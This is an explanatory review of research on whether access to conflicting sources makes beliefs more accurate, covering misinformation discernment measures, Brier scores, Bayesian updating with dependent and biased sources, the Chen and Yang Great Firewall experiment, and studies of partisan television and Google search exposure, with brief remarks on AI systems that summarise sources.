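# Whether access to conflicting sources makes beliefs more accurate, and what that means for AI systems that select and summarise information

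## How belief accuracy is measured

Many people assume that hearing several sides of a dispute brings someone closer to the truth than hearing only one. The classic defence of this idea is chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms everyone who might have heard it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct an error. More commonly, it contains some part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if it is plainly wrong, people who never hear it lose the "clearer perception and livelier impression of truth, produced by its collision with error".

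Mill was writing against censorship, so his claim is mostly about whole societies over long periods. The modern version, about one person reading online for a few hours, is much stronger, and Mill did not quite hold it. He thought facts have no effect on a mind until someone brings them before it. He conceded that free discussion often makes sects more sectarian, and that the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". He also made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and a student can learn a theorem well without hearing anyone deny it.

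### From an available source to an accurate belief

Sources conflict when they support incompatible answers to the same factual question, as when one article reports that a city's new speed limit cut accidents and another reports that it did not. Access is the ability to reach both articles, which anyone with an internet connection has. Uptake is reading, watching or hearing them. After uptake, a belief may change in either direction or stay the same. Belief change is distinct from belief accuracy, which is how closely a person's factual beliefs match the best available evidence on what is true.

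Researchers have named common failures at each step. People may choose sources that already agree with them (selective exposure). They may search for a phrase that presupposes one answer, such as "caffeine health risks" (a narrow query), or a phrase for which few reliable pages exist, so that unreliable pages fill the results (a data void). Five articles may all repeat one press release, which makes them dependent sources and much weaker evidence than five separate investigations. A correction may leave a reader believing the false claim more strongly than before (the so-called backfire effect).

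An AI mediator is an AI system that comes between a user and the sources by choosing, ranking, summarising or arguing from them. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether coffee raises blood pressure and get one paragraph drawn from half a dozen web pages, or search for a mayoral candidate and read only the AI-written summary above the links. Both people still have access to the original pages, but their uptake is of the summary, whose accuracy depends on which pages it draws on and how much space it gives each one. Giving two answers equal space when the evidence strongly favours one is false balance. Some mediators argue for a particular answer. Researchers study this with AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a person, and compare it with a single adviser, in which one system argues for one answer.

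### Scoring a set of beliefs

The simplest measure is the share of claims a person judges correctly, with one point for believing a true claim and one for rejecting a false claim. The test must include both kinds of claim, but many misinformation experiments have shown people only false headlines. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) objected in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that this design cannot distinguish people who have become better at telling true from false from people who have stopped believing anything. They recommend measuring discernment instead, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false items. With yes-or-no answers, this is the fraction of true claims a person believes minus the fraction of false claims they believe.

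Take a reader who judges ten true and ten false headlines, then reads more widely for a week and judges them again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False headlines believed | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Headlines believed in total | 9 | 11 |
| Headlines judged correctly | 6 + 7 = 13 (65%) | 7 + 6 = 13 (65%) |
| Discernment | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

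A reader can become more trusting of headlines without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. Her beliefs would then appear more accurate in a survey that used only true headlines, and less accurate in one that used only false headlines.

*Political diversity in your social circle might come with a surprising trade-off* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a survey in which Americans with politically mixed social networks trusted political information on social media more than other people did, whether it was true or false. This matches the pattern in the table, but it is only an association; perhaps trusting people make more varied friends. Searching online to check a false story can also raise belief in it. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, which summarises a meta-analysis of 31 US studies, distinguishes between skill at telling true news from false and the general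 tendency to call news true. Familiarity with a headline raises that tendency.

The largest pooled analysis in this area is *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Discernment, the gap between ratings of true and false news, did not differ significantly between headlines that favoured participants' own political side and headlines that favoured the other side. But participants were much more inclined to doubt the other side's headlines, whether true or false. A reader can therefore discount all of the other side's news and still score normally on discernment, so a normal score doesn't show that exposure to that news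 would inform them.

Studies should therefore report acceptance rates for true and false news alongside discernment. Pfänder and Altay imagine one group that accepts 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another that accepts 80% of true news and 50% of false news. Both have a discernment of 30 percentage points, but the first group's main error is rejecting true news, while the second's is accepting false news.

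The number of correct judgements also depends on the mix of true and false claims. In the table, true and false headlines are equally common, so an extra true belief and an extra false belief cancel out. If the reader instead meets 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, and her rates of belief rise as before, from 60% to 70% for true headlines and from 30% to 40% for false ones, her correct judgements rise from 61 (54 + 7) to 69 (63 + 6), while discernment stays at 0.3. Guay and colleagues note that true news is far more common than false news on social media, and that using the plain difference means treating a false belief as doing as much harm as a true one does good. Researchers can weight the two differently, but they should say so before collecting the data.

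A more technical criticism of discernment scores applies when people answer on a scale, say from 1 to 7, instead of yes or no. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, simulated participants whose ability to separate true from false items stayed the same while their use of the scale changed. The gap between the average ratings of true and false items was about 1.0 when participants spread their answers over all seven points, and 2.18 when they answered mostly with 1s and 7s. An intervention that only made people give more extreme ratings could therefore appear to improve their discernment. Higham and colleagues prefer a measure from signal detection theory, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which barely changed across their scenarios. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true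 item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The criticism seems right, and it is a reason to treat small differences in average ratings with some suspicion.

### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, unlike the measures above, distinguishes a person who is nearly certain from one who is guessing. It is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about eighty will be correct.

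Calibration alone is a weak standard, however. Someone who says "50%" to all twenty headlines in the table is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are true, and has displayed no knowledge at all. The Brier score gives credit for both knowledge and honest confidence. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist looking for a fair way to grade forecasts. For a single claim the score is

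(stated probability − truth)²,

where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A person who gives a claim 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false. Saying 50% always costs 0.25. A person's overall score is the average across claims.

Because the error is squared, people can't improve their average score by overstating or understating their confidence. If claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, someone who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Always saying 100% averages 0.30, and always saying 50% averages 0.25. If claims are true with frequency *p* and a person always says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

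A less calibrated person can be more accurate than a perfectly calibrated one. Someone who gives 80% to every true headline and 20% to every false one is underconfident, because the answers she leans towards are always right. Her Brier score is 0.04, far better than the 0.25 of the perfectly calibrated guesser.

### Moderate beliefs and warmer feelings

People often judge a discussion between opponents by whether the two sides move closer together, which can happen even when one side becomes less accurate. Suppose a claim is true, one group gives it a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and both settle on 50% after talking. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to zero, but the first group's Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25, while the second group's improves from 0.64 to 0.25.

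Suppose two groups of equal size start with 80% and 20% confidence in a true claim, and discussion moves both to 50%. Their average Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.25, but it would have improved by the same amount if the claim had been false. Because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily, moving two such groups to their midpoint always improves the average, even when nobody has learned anything about the question. Average confidence in the claim is 50% both before and after the discussion. If both groups had instead settled at 80%, or both at 20%, a measure of polarisation would have shown the same result, although everyone would have scored 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

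*A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) also separates false belief from polarisation. It gives the example of talk with no regard for truth, which may create fewer false beliefs than statements that mislead without being literally false, though both may polarise people.

Political scientists call the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one affective polarisation. In surveys, people with a wider gap also tend to believe more misinformation, so reducing the hostility might help people tell true from false. Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, with 785 American partisans who share political news on social media. The data are from May 2021, and the paper appeared in a journal under a different author order,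 as Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026).

Each participant played two rounds of a money game with a partner they were told belonged to the opposing party. The partner was actually a script that gave either $8 or nothing in each round. Half the participants then judged the accuracy of one headline, a common way to get people to think about truth. Finally, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share a set of true and false headlines.

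Affective polarisation was lower in the group with the generous partner than in the group with the stingy partner, by 4.7 points toward ordinary party members and 5.1 points toward politicians. These effects are typical. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments, found an average reduction of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Truth discernment hardly differed between the groups, with a difference of −0.009 points on the six-point scale and a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Willingness to share rose by 0.109 for true headlines and 0.117 for false ones. Neither rise is statistically distinguishable from zero, though if they are real, they follow the same pattern as the reader's in the table.

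The experiment measured discernment in what people would share, not what they believed, and people can share stories they doubt. The closest evidence on belief is a 2024 experiment by the political scientist Libby Jenke, who used the same kind of game. Jenke concluded that reducing affective polarisation reduces belief in misinformation. Calianos and colleagues argue that this conclusion depends on strong statistical assumptions, and that the game itself had no direct effect on belief in Jenke's data. A larger change in feelings might have a greater effect, as an earlier experiment with a three-round version of the game changed feelings towards ordinary partisans by 14.3 points. For now, there is little reason to treat warmer feelings as a sign of more accurate beliefs.

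### Deciding what is true

Researchers need an answer key to calculate any of these scores. For news headlines, they usually use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers such as PolitiFact or Snopes. They tend to use expert consensus for health and science, and official figures for questions about crime, unemployment or immigration.

Fact-checkers' verdicts do not always fit a true-or-false coding. Calianos and colleagues coded as false a headline reporting Joe Biden's statement that a Black man, not Edison, invented the lightbulb. They had to drop it because Biden did say this, so a reader who called the headline true would have been right about the quotation even though the claim about the lightbulb is wrong. Two more of their "false" headlines were arguably exaggerated paraphrases of real reports, although leaving those out made little difference to the main results.

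The selection of headlines is probably the bigger problem. Fact-checkers do not pick stories at random, and a false story that has already attracted a fact-check may be unusually easy to spot. In three papers that Pfänder and Altay found, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had them rated soon afterwards. Discernment in those studies was lower than the overall average, and participants erred towards believing false news, the reverse of the main finding. All three studies were American, so country may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that the popular view that people are rather good at spotting falsehoods depends partly on which falsehoods researchers choose.

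Expert consensus can change. Official advice on face masks did so within months in 2020, so a person who disagreed with the experts in March might have agreed with them by summer without learning anything. Mill's remark that every age has held opinions which later ages found absurd also applies to answer keys. Accuracy scores are therefore relative to a date, which is why the definition of belief accuracy refers to the best available evidence. Agencies also revise official figures, and their definitions may differ from everyday ones. The usual unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so someone who thinks the "real" number is higher may be using another definition rather than making a mistake.

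To measure accuracy, researchers mostly choose claims whose truth or falsehood few experts dispute. This makes the scoring defensible, but the tests rarely include questions on which the evidence is still unsettled, where a second source might be most useful.

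## When another source should improve a belief in theory

How much a new source should change a reader's mind depends mostly on how often that source is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact amount. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write it in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

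Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. A ratio above 1 should make the reader more confident that the answer is yes, a ratio below 1 should make her less confident, and a ratio of 1 should leave her belief unchanged.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a city's new speed limit cut accidents, and starts at even odds. A newspaper that gets such questions right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, reports that it did. The newspaper would print this with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3 and her probability rises to 70%. Each further independent source multiplies the odds again. Sources are independent if, given the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by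 another more likely.

| What she reads | Odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| One 70% source says yes | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Two 70% sources say yes | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| One 70% source says yes, another says no | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A 90% source says yes, a 60% source says no | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A 90% source and a 60% source both say yes | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

Two equally reliable sources that disagree should leave a reader's belief where it was before she read them. If a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts one that is right 60% of the time, she should be 86% confident that the better source is right, slightly less than if she had read it alone. Settling on 50% because the sources disagree would discard most of what she knows.

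### Blackwell's result

The statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare "experiments", meaning anything whose outcome depends on the truth, such as a newspaper report. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than another if a person could do at least as well with the first as with the second in every possible decision. As Tamuz (2026) explains in *The Value and Cost of Information*, this is true exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that someone who had the first could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell proved this equivalence in 1951 for questions with two possible answers. Sherman and Stein showed that it holds for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of their result and removed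 that restriction.

A reader with two newspapers can always ignore one and decide as she would have with only the other. So free information cannot lower the expected quality of her decisions, provided she knows how reliable it is.

This guarantee holds only on average, so a source can still mislead her on a given day. If the 90% source is right and the 60% source is wrong, reading the second lowers her confidence in the truth from 90% to 86%.

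A second source may also leave a reader's decisions no more accurate. With one paper that has a 70% chance of being right, she picks the right answer 70% of the time. Two such papers agree 58% of the time, and they are right in 49 of every 58 such cases. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, so she has to guess and is right half the time. Out of 100 cases, she is right in 49 + 21 = 70, the same as with one paper. Her expected Brier score still improves from 0.21 to 0.18 (lower is better), because she now knows when she is guessing. A study that only counted right and wrong answers could therefore miss this benefit. A third paper breaks the ties and raises her accuracy to 78%.

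### Copies

Now suppose the second newspaper reprints the first one's story without checking it. It would have printed the same words whether the story was true or false, so once she has read the first paper, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 70%.

In experiments, people often count copies as fresh evidence, which can make their beliefs much less accurate. A reader who sees the original and two copies, and treats them as three independent reports, ends up 93% confident. She is still right only 70% of the time, so her average Brier score is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by reading nothing and saying 50% to everything. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't apply because she is wrong about how reliable the second and third articles are.

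Most reprints provide at least some evidence that a story is true. If an editor would reprint 90% of true stories and only 60% of false ones, the decision to reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as a report from an independent source that is right 60% of the time.

### Sources with something to gain

The newspapers so far have made honest mistakes, but many sources want the reader to reach a particular answer. Courts and parliaments rely on the idea that opposing advocates will together bring out everything relevant. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986. They considered parties who give a decision maker verifiable information, which means the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

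If a motoring club and a road-safety charity both hold the city's complete accident records, and the council must decide whether to keep the speed limit, each group will produce any figure that hurts the other's case. The council will then see everything, even if it is quite naive. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) in *Competition in Persuasion*, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

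A sophisticated council might not need the charity. If it knows what the club wants and that the club has the records, it can treat silence as an admission. A club with excellent figures would show them, so the council can infer from silence that the figures are less than excellent. A club with merely good figures would then show them too, and so on, until only a club with the worst figures has no reason to show them. This reasoning fails if the council does not know what the club could have shown. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve this problem for a naive or poorly informed decision maker either, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision maker is trying to serve those interests.

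The result depends mostly on the assumption that evidence is verifiable. A reader comparing two newspaper columnists can seldom check what either of them claims, and if both are free to invent things, a denial is just another unverified claim. The result also needs someone who both holds the damaging fact and benefits from revealing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that in their model no party can drown out another with useless messages, a condition that is easier to meet in a courtroom than on the internet.

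Competition can even reduce the information available, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show in an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2, and each company can either publish a test showing which patients its drug helps or publish nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them.

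| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25% each | 40% for 1, 20% for 2 |
| Company 1 publishes | 20% for 1, 40% for 2 | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all patients. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent and patients learn nothing. If the two companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would both publish. The problem disappears if each can test the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is certain never to produce less information than collusion only if, whenever the parties could together produce a more informative outcome, each could also produce it alone. Adding competing sources does not guarantee this.

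### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Everything so far assumes that the reader knows what a piece of evidence means. Jern and colleagues describe two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Neither makes an error of logic, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

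Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen between people who agree on how the evidence comes about and differ only in their starting probabilities. If the evidence depends only on the answer, two such people must move in the same direction, so they cannot move apart. They also cannot both move towards the middle, which is the outcome people usually hope for. Either outcome requires another factor that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white.

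Jern and colleagues' main example is a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards, the two groups' views were further apart. Psychologists had generally taken this as a sign of irrationality. Jern and colleagues suppose instead that researchers tend to find what experts already believe. A study then gets the true answer with probability 0.9 when the experts are right, but only 0.5 when they are wrong, because the experts' opinion and the truth influence the result in opposite directions.

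The chance that one study finds deterrence and the other does not, in a given order, is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Now suppose Alice and Bob each believe that most experts disagree with them.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the death penalty deters, before reading | 80% | 20% |
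| Probability that experts think it deters | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of these two studies if it deters | 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 | 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122 |
| Chance of these two studies if it does not | 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122 | 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| Probability that it deters, after reading | 88% | 12% |

Alice and Bob have both followed Bayes' rule correctly, and they have moved from 60 points apart to 75. Their average Brier score has worsened from 0.34 to 0.39, and would have done so whichever of them was right. Blackwell's result still holds, because it concerns the average over everything the studies might have found, calculated with each reader's own probabilities. Before reading, Alice and Bob each expect their own score to improve from 0.16 to 0.13. But their starting probabilities contradict each other, and the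 theorem doesn't guarantee that either of them is correct.

The divergence also depends on how the two studies reached them. If Alice knew that someone had deliberately picked one study from each side, she would learn nothing about the experts from seeing one of each, because she would have seen that whatever the truth was. Unless one study was visibly better than the other, she should stay at 80%.

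Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out that participants reasoned this way. When they simulated situations of this general kind with randomly chosen probabilities, the beliefs of correct reasoners diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials. So divergence doesn't depend on very carefully chosen numbers, but it isn't the usual result of reading the same thing. *Rational Irrationality* applies the same kind of model to experimental data on climate change beliefs to identify which background assumptions contribute to polarisation.

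Under Bayes' rule, a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before Alice opens the two studies, she sees a 30% chance that both are in favour, which would raise her probability to 96%, a 40% chance that they are split, which would raise it to 88%, and a 30% chance that both are against, which would lower it to 54%. The weighted average is 80%, her current probability. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that real polarisation breaks this rule, because people can often foresee which way their opinions will go. Someone who can predict that a year of reading a certain newspaper will move her to the right should, on the standard theory, have moved already. Dorst concludes that no account of background beliefs or trust can make predictable polarisation rational under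 standard Bayesian assumptions, and he gives up those assumptions rather than call people irrational. Either way, the examples of the chess players and the death penalty readers explain unexpected disagreements better than predictable ones.

### Learning which sources to trust

According to classical theorems, two people who see the same long run of informative evidence should end up agreeing, however far apart they began, as long as neither ruled out the truth at the start. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this result depends on everyone knowing exactly how often each kind of evidence would appear if each possible answer were true.

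In one of their examples, a university president must decide on a promotion, and the candidate's department says that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there are impressive and five are more so, but at 2,000 the president starts to doubt the department's claim about the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country suggests a faulty detector. Once people allow even a very slight chance that a source is unreliable in this way, the same unlimited evidence can support two answers. Each of two people can be almost certain that she will learn the truth, and almost certain that the other will still disagree with her.

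This matters less for someone reading a dozen articles. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. Lasting disagreement also depends on the form of the doubts. In their main example, it arises if people assign a fair amount of probability to extreme possibilities, but not if that probability falls as fast as in a normal distribution.

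The model in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, is closer to ordinary news reading. People follow a long series of issues, such as whether masks work or how much electoral fraud there was, and never find out the true answers. They judge each outlet by how well its reports match their own reasoning. They know that their reasoning is unreliable, but they are certain that it isn't politically slanted, and in this they are slightly wrong. In the simplest version, a reader's trust in an outlet settles at

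outlet's accuracy + (reader's bias × outlet's bias) ÷ reader's own accuracy

Accuracy is the correlation with the truth. Bias is the correlation with the part of the conservative position that the truth does not explain, so it is negative for a left-wing slant.

Suppose a reader's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a rightward bias of 0.1. Her trust in a neutral outlet with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6, which matches its accuracy. Her trust in a right-wing outlet with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 is 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2 = 0.65, so she prefers it to the neutral outlet even though it is half as accurate. Her trust in a left-wing outlet with the same accuracy and the opposite bias is −0.05, so she ignores it. If her own accuracy were 0.5, with the same bias, her trust in the right-wing outlet would fall to 0.44 and she would choose the neutral one. A small bias therefore distorts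 trust most in people who know little about the subject, because they have little else to judge the outlets by.

Showing readers all the outlets can increase or reduce disagreement among them, depending on how biased they are. Gentzkow and colleagues consider a market with one neutral outlet and one partisan outlet on each side. Readers with a very small bias would all choose the neutral outlet if they could follow only one, and would agree with one another. Given all three, they would combine the reports in a way that matches their own slant, and disagree more. Readers with a somewhat larger bias would choose a partisan outlet more slanted than they are if they could follow only one, so access to all three reduces their disagreement.

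More competition between outlets can also make reporting less accurate in this model. A single outlet with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning readers does best by being accurate and neutral, but free entry brings in partisan outlets that suit each side. Milgrom and Roberts reached a more favourable conclusion about opposed parties because their decision maker could verify the evidence, whereas readers in this model can check a report only against their own opinions.

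### When access should help

Access to conflicting sources should make beliefs more accurate if people read the other source and have a fair idea of how reliable it is and whether it repeats something they have already seen. They also need some way to judge a source besides whether it agrees with them. With partisan sources, it helps a great deal if readers can check the evidence and if someone who holds facts that one side would rather hide gains by publishing them.

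Readers can benefit from a source without meeting these conditions perfectly. Someone who starts at even odds and mistakes a 70% source for an 80% one will have an average Brier score of 0.22, still better than the 0.25 she would get by reading nothing. Reading the source would worsen her score only if she believed it was right more than 90% of the time. Counting copies of the same report as separate evidence can push her past that point with only three articles.

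Blackwell's result also doesn't account for the time it takes to read. A person who already has a source that is right 90% of the time will never change her yes-or-no answer because of one that is right 60% of the time, so she may reasonably skip it. Some people who rarely read the other side may therefore be using their time sensibly, while others may have learned to trust the wrong outlet, and an observer can't easily tell them apart.

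## Whether people use the opposing sources open to them

People in countries with a free press can already reach opposing sources, so researchers there seldom see what happens when access begins. China offers a clearer test because the government's Great Firewall blocks the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times* and many other foreign news sites. In 2015, software that bypassed the block was free or cost up to $25 a month, yet only a few per cent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it.

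In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave away software for bypassing internet censorship. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, set aside 331 who already used such tools, and randomly divided the rest into four groups.

| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free access | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free access for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

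The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and explained that these often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese outlets. Over the next two, they could take four short quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that could be found on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students knew that the software's server logged the foreign sites they visited.

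### Access with and without encouragement

Only 55% of the students who got free access alone ever activated it. Missed emails don't explain this, since 86% of students who won a video-streaming subscription in the same way, at the same time, activated it within a week. Students who kept using the software spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and almost none on foreign news sites. Chen and Yang couldn't see what students read on the big platforms, so some may have come across censored news there, but the students' total browsing did not rise in weeks with more censored news.

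The newsletters made no visible difference to what students read, but the quizzes did. Students who had activated the software and could earn the $2.50 read *The New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments ended. Over the following year, the encouraged group read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than the group with access alone, counting students who never activated the software as zero. That is a small difference, although paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes on the paper's website. The students also seem to have been reading for the news itself, since their reading time more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not report. When the free subscription ended, 23% of them paid to renew it.

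Chen and Yang think uptake was low because students underestimated how much foreign outlets would add to what they already read. Someone who believes a source has nothing to offer won't open it, so never discovers the mistake. After the quizzes, students rated foreign outlets as more informative and trusted them more, though Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit could also account for some of the lasting effect. Fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain the low uptake, since a few dollars would hardly overcome it and most participants used the logged connection to look at pornography at least once. Ignorance of censorship doesn't explain it either, since fewer than 1% were unaware of it.

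In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concluded, "We need to tell people where to look." His results suggest that this is not enough, because the newsletters told students where to look, but the students started reading only when someone paid them to.

### What the students learned

At the end of the experiment, Chen and Yang asked seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored. Students with both access and encouragement answered 0.9 more questions correctly, on average, than students without access. They did no better or worse on events that domestic media had covered, so the foreign news does not appear to have displaced what they learned from domestic media. They were also 42% more likely to have heard of recent protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Hardly anyone claimed to know of the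 "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest that Chen and Yang had invented, so the students had not simply become more likely to say yes.

The extra source did not improve the encouraged students' economic forecasts. All participants could earn a bonus for predicting official figures accurately. On average, the encouraged students expected the Shanghai share index to end 2017 at 3,046, while the other students expected about 3,363. It closed at 3,307, so the encouraged students' forecast was 261 points too low and the others' was about 56 points too high. The encouraged students also raised their forecast of US economic growth, which moved it further from the actual rate. Their confidence in their forecasts barely changed. One year's share prices are a poor test of judgement, but these forecasts are among the few answers in the experiment that Chen and Yang could compare with a later outcome.

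Attitudes changed a great deal. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower among encouraged students than among those who had not read foreign news, and satisfaction with the government's economic performance was 1.25 points lower. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21%. There is no established right answer to how much a person should trust a government, so none of these changes is evidence for or against accuracy. The encouraged students became more like those who had been using such software all along, but Chen and Yang warn that this doesn't necessarily mean they moved towards the truth.

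The knowledge gains are the best-supported result, but they come from unusually able students and a single well-resourced newspaper. About a quarter of participants dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The newspaper supplied facts that the students' other sources left out. Readers with a free press more often have the basic facts already and get a second interpretation of them from an opposing source, which may teach them less.

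### Partisan television in the United States

Where the press is free, researchers usually measure selective exposure by recording what people watch or read. The possible results of selective exposure are popularly called echo chambers and filter bubbles. An echo chamber is a set of sources that mostly agree with a person, who has usually chosen them herself. A filter bubble is similar, but an algorithm creates it by predicting what she will like.

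The best evidence for echo chambers comes from television. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, combined viewing records with voter registrations and surveys. They counted Fox News as right-wing and CNN and MSNBC as left-wing. About 15% of Americans watched more than eight hours a month of partisan television, and most of these viewers stuck to one side. Lempinen (2023), in *Love Fox?*, reports more detailed figures from an earlier version of the work. Among registered Republicans who watched that much Fox News, only 13% also watched at least an hour a month of national broadcast news, which is less partisan. The figure for Democrats who watched CNN or MSNBC was 36%. In both parties, fewer than 10% watched four hours a month of the other side's channels.

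More than half of the partisan channels' viewers were independents, weak partisans or supporters of the other party, and they too tended to watch only one side. A preference for agreement therefore doesn't fully explain one-sided viewing. Broockman and Kalla suggest that people start watching for the presenters and the drama and then form a habit (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought*). Such viewers may be more likely to change their minds than committed partisans, a possibility Broockman and Kalla tested by paying Fox viewers to watch CNN.

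Television seems to separate people politically much more than the web does. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) tracked large panels of American adults from 2016 to 2019 for *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. They counted someone as segregated in a given month if at least half of their news time went to sources on one political side. An average of 17% of Americans were segregated through television and about 4% online. Television viewers were also several times more likely than online readers to keep the same partisan diet from month to month.

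These percentages depend heavily on how "segregated" is defined. If CNN no longer counts as partisan and the threshold rises from half of news time to three-quarters, the television figure falls from 17% to about 9%, and a similar change reduces the online figure to about 1%. Under the looser definition, a viewer can count as segregated while spending nearly half her news time on other sources.

### What Google shows and what people click

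Web browsing records show which pages people opened, but not what else was on the screen. Researchers need both to separate users' choices from the algorithm's effects. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension that saved each page of Google results as a volunteer saw it. Several hundred Americans installed it around the 2018 and 2020 elections.

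Robertson and colleagues gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats by the average scores of the sites each group saw, clicked and visited.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
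| News sites they clicked in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed Republicans and Democrats similar sites, but they chose somewhat different ones. The small difference in their search results was largely due to demographics and what people typed, so there was little sign of a filter bubble. A slanted search phrase can still produce slanted results, however. After allowing for search phrases, strong Republicans clicked on sites further to the right than independents did, while strong Democrats did not differ reliably from independents.

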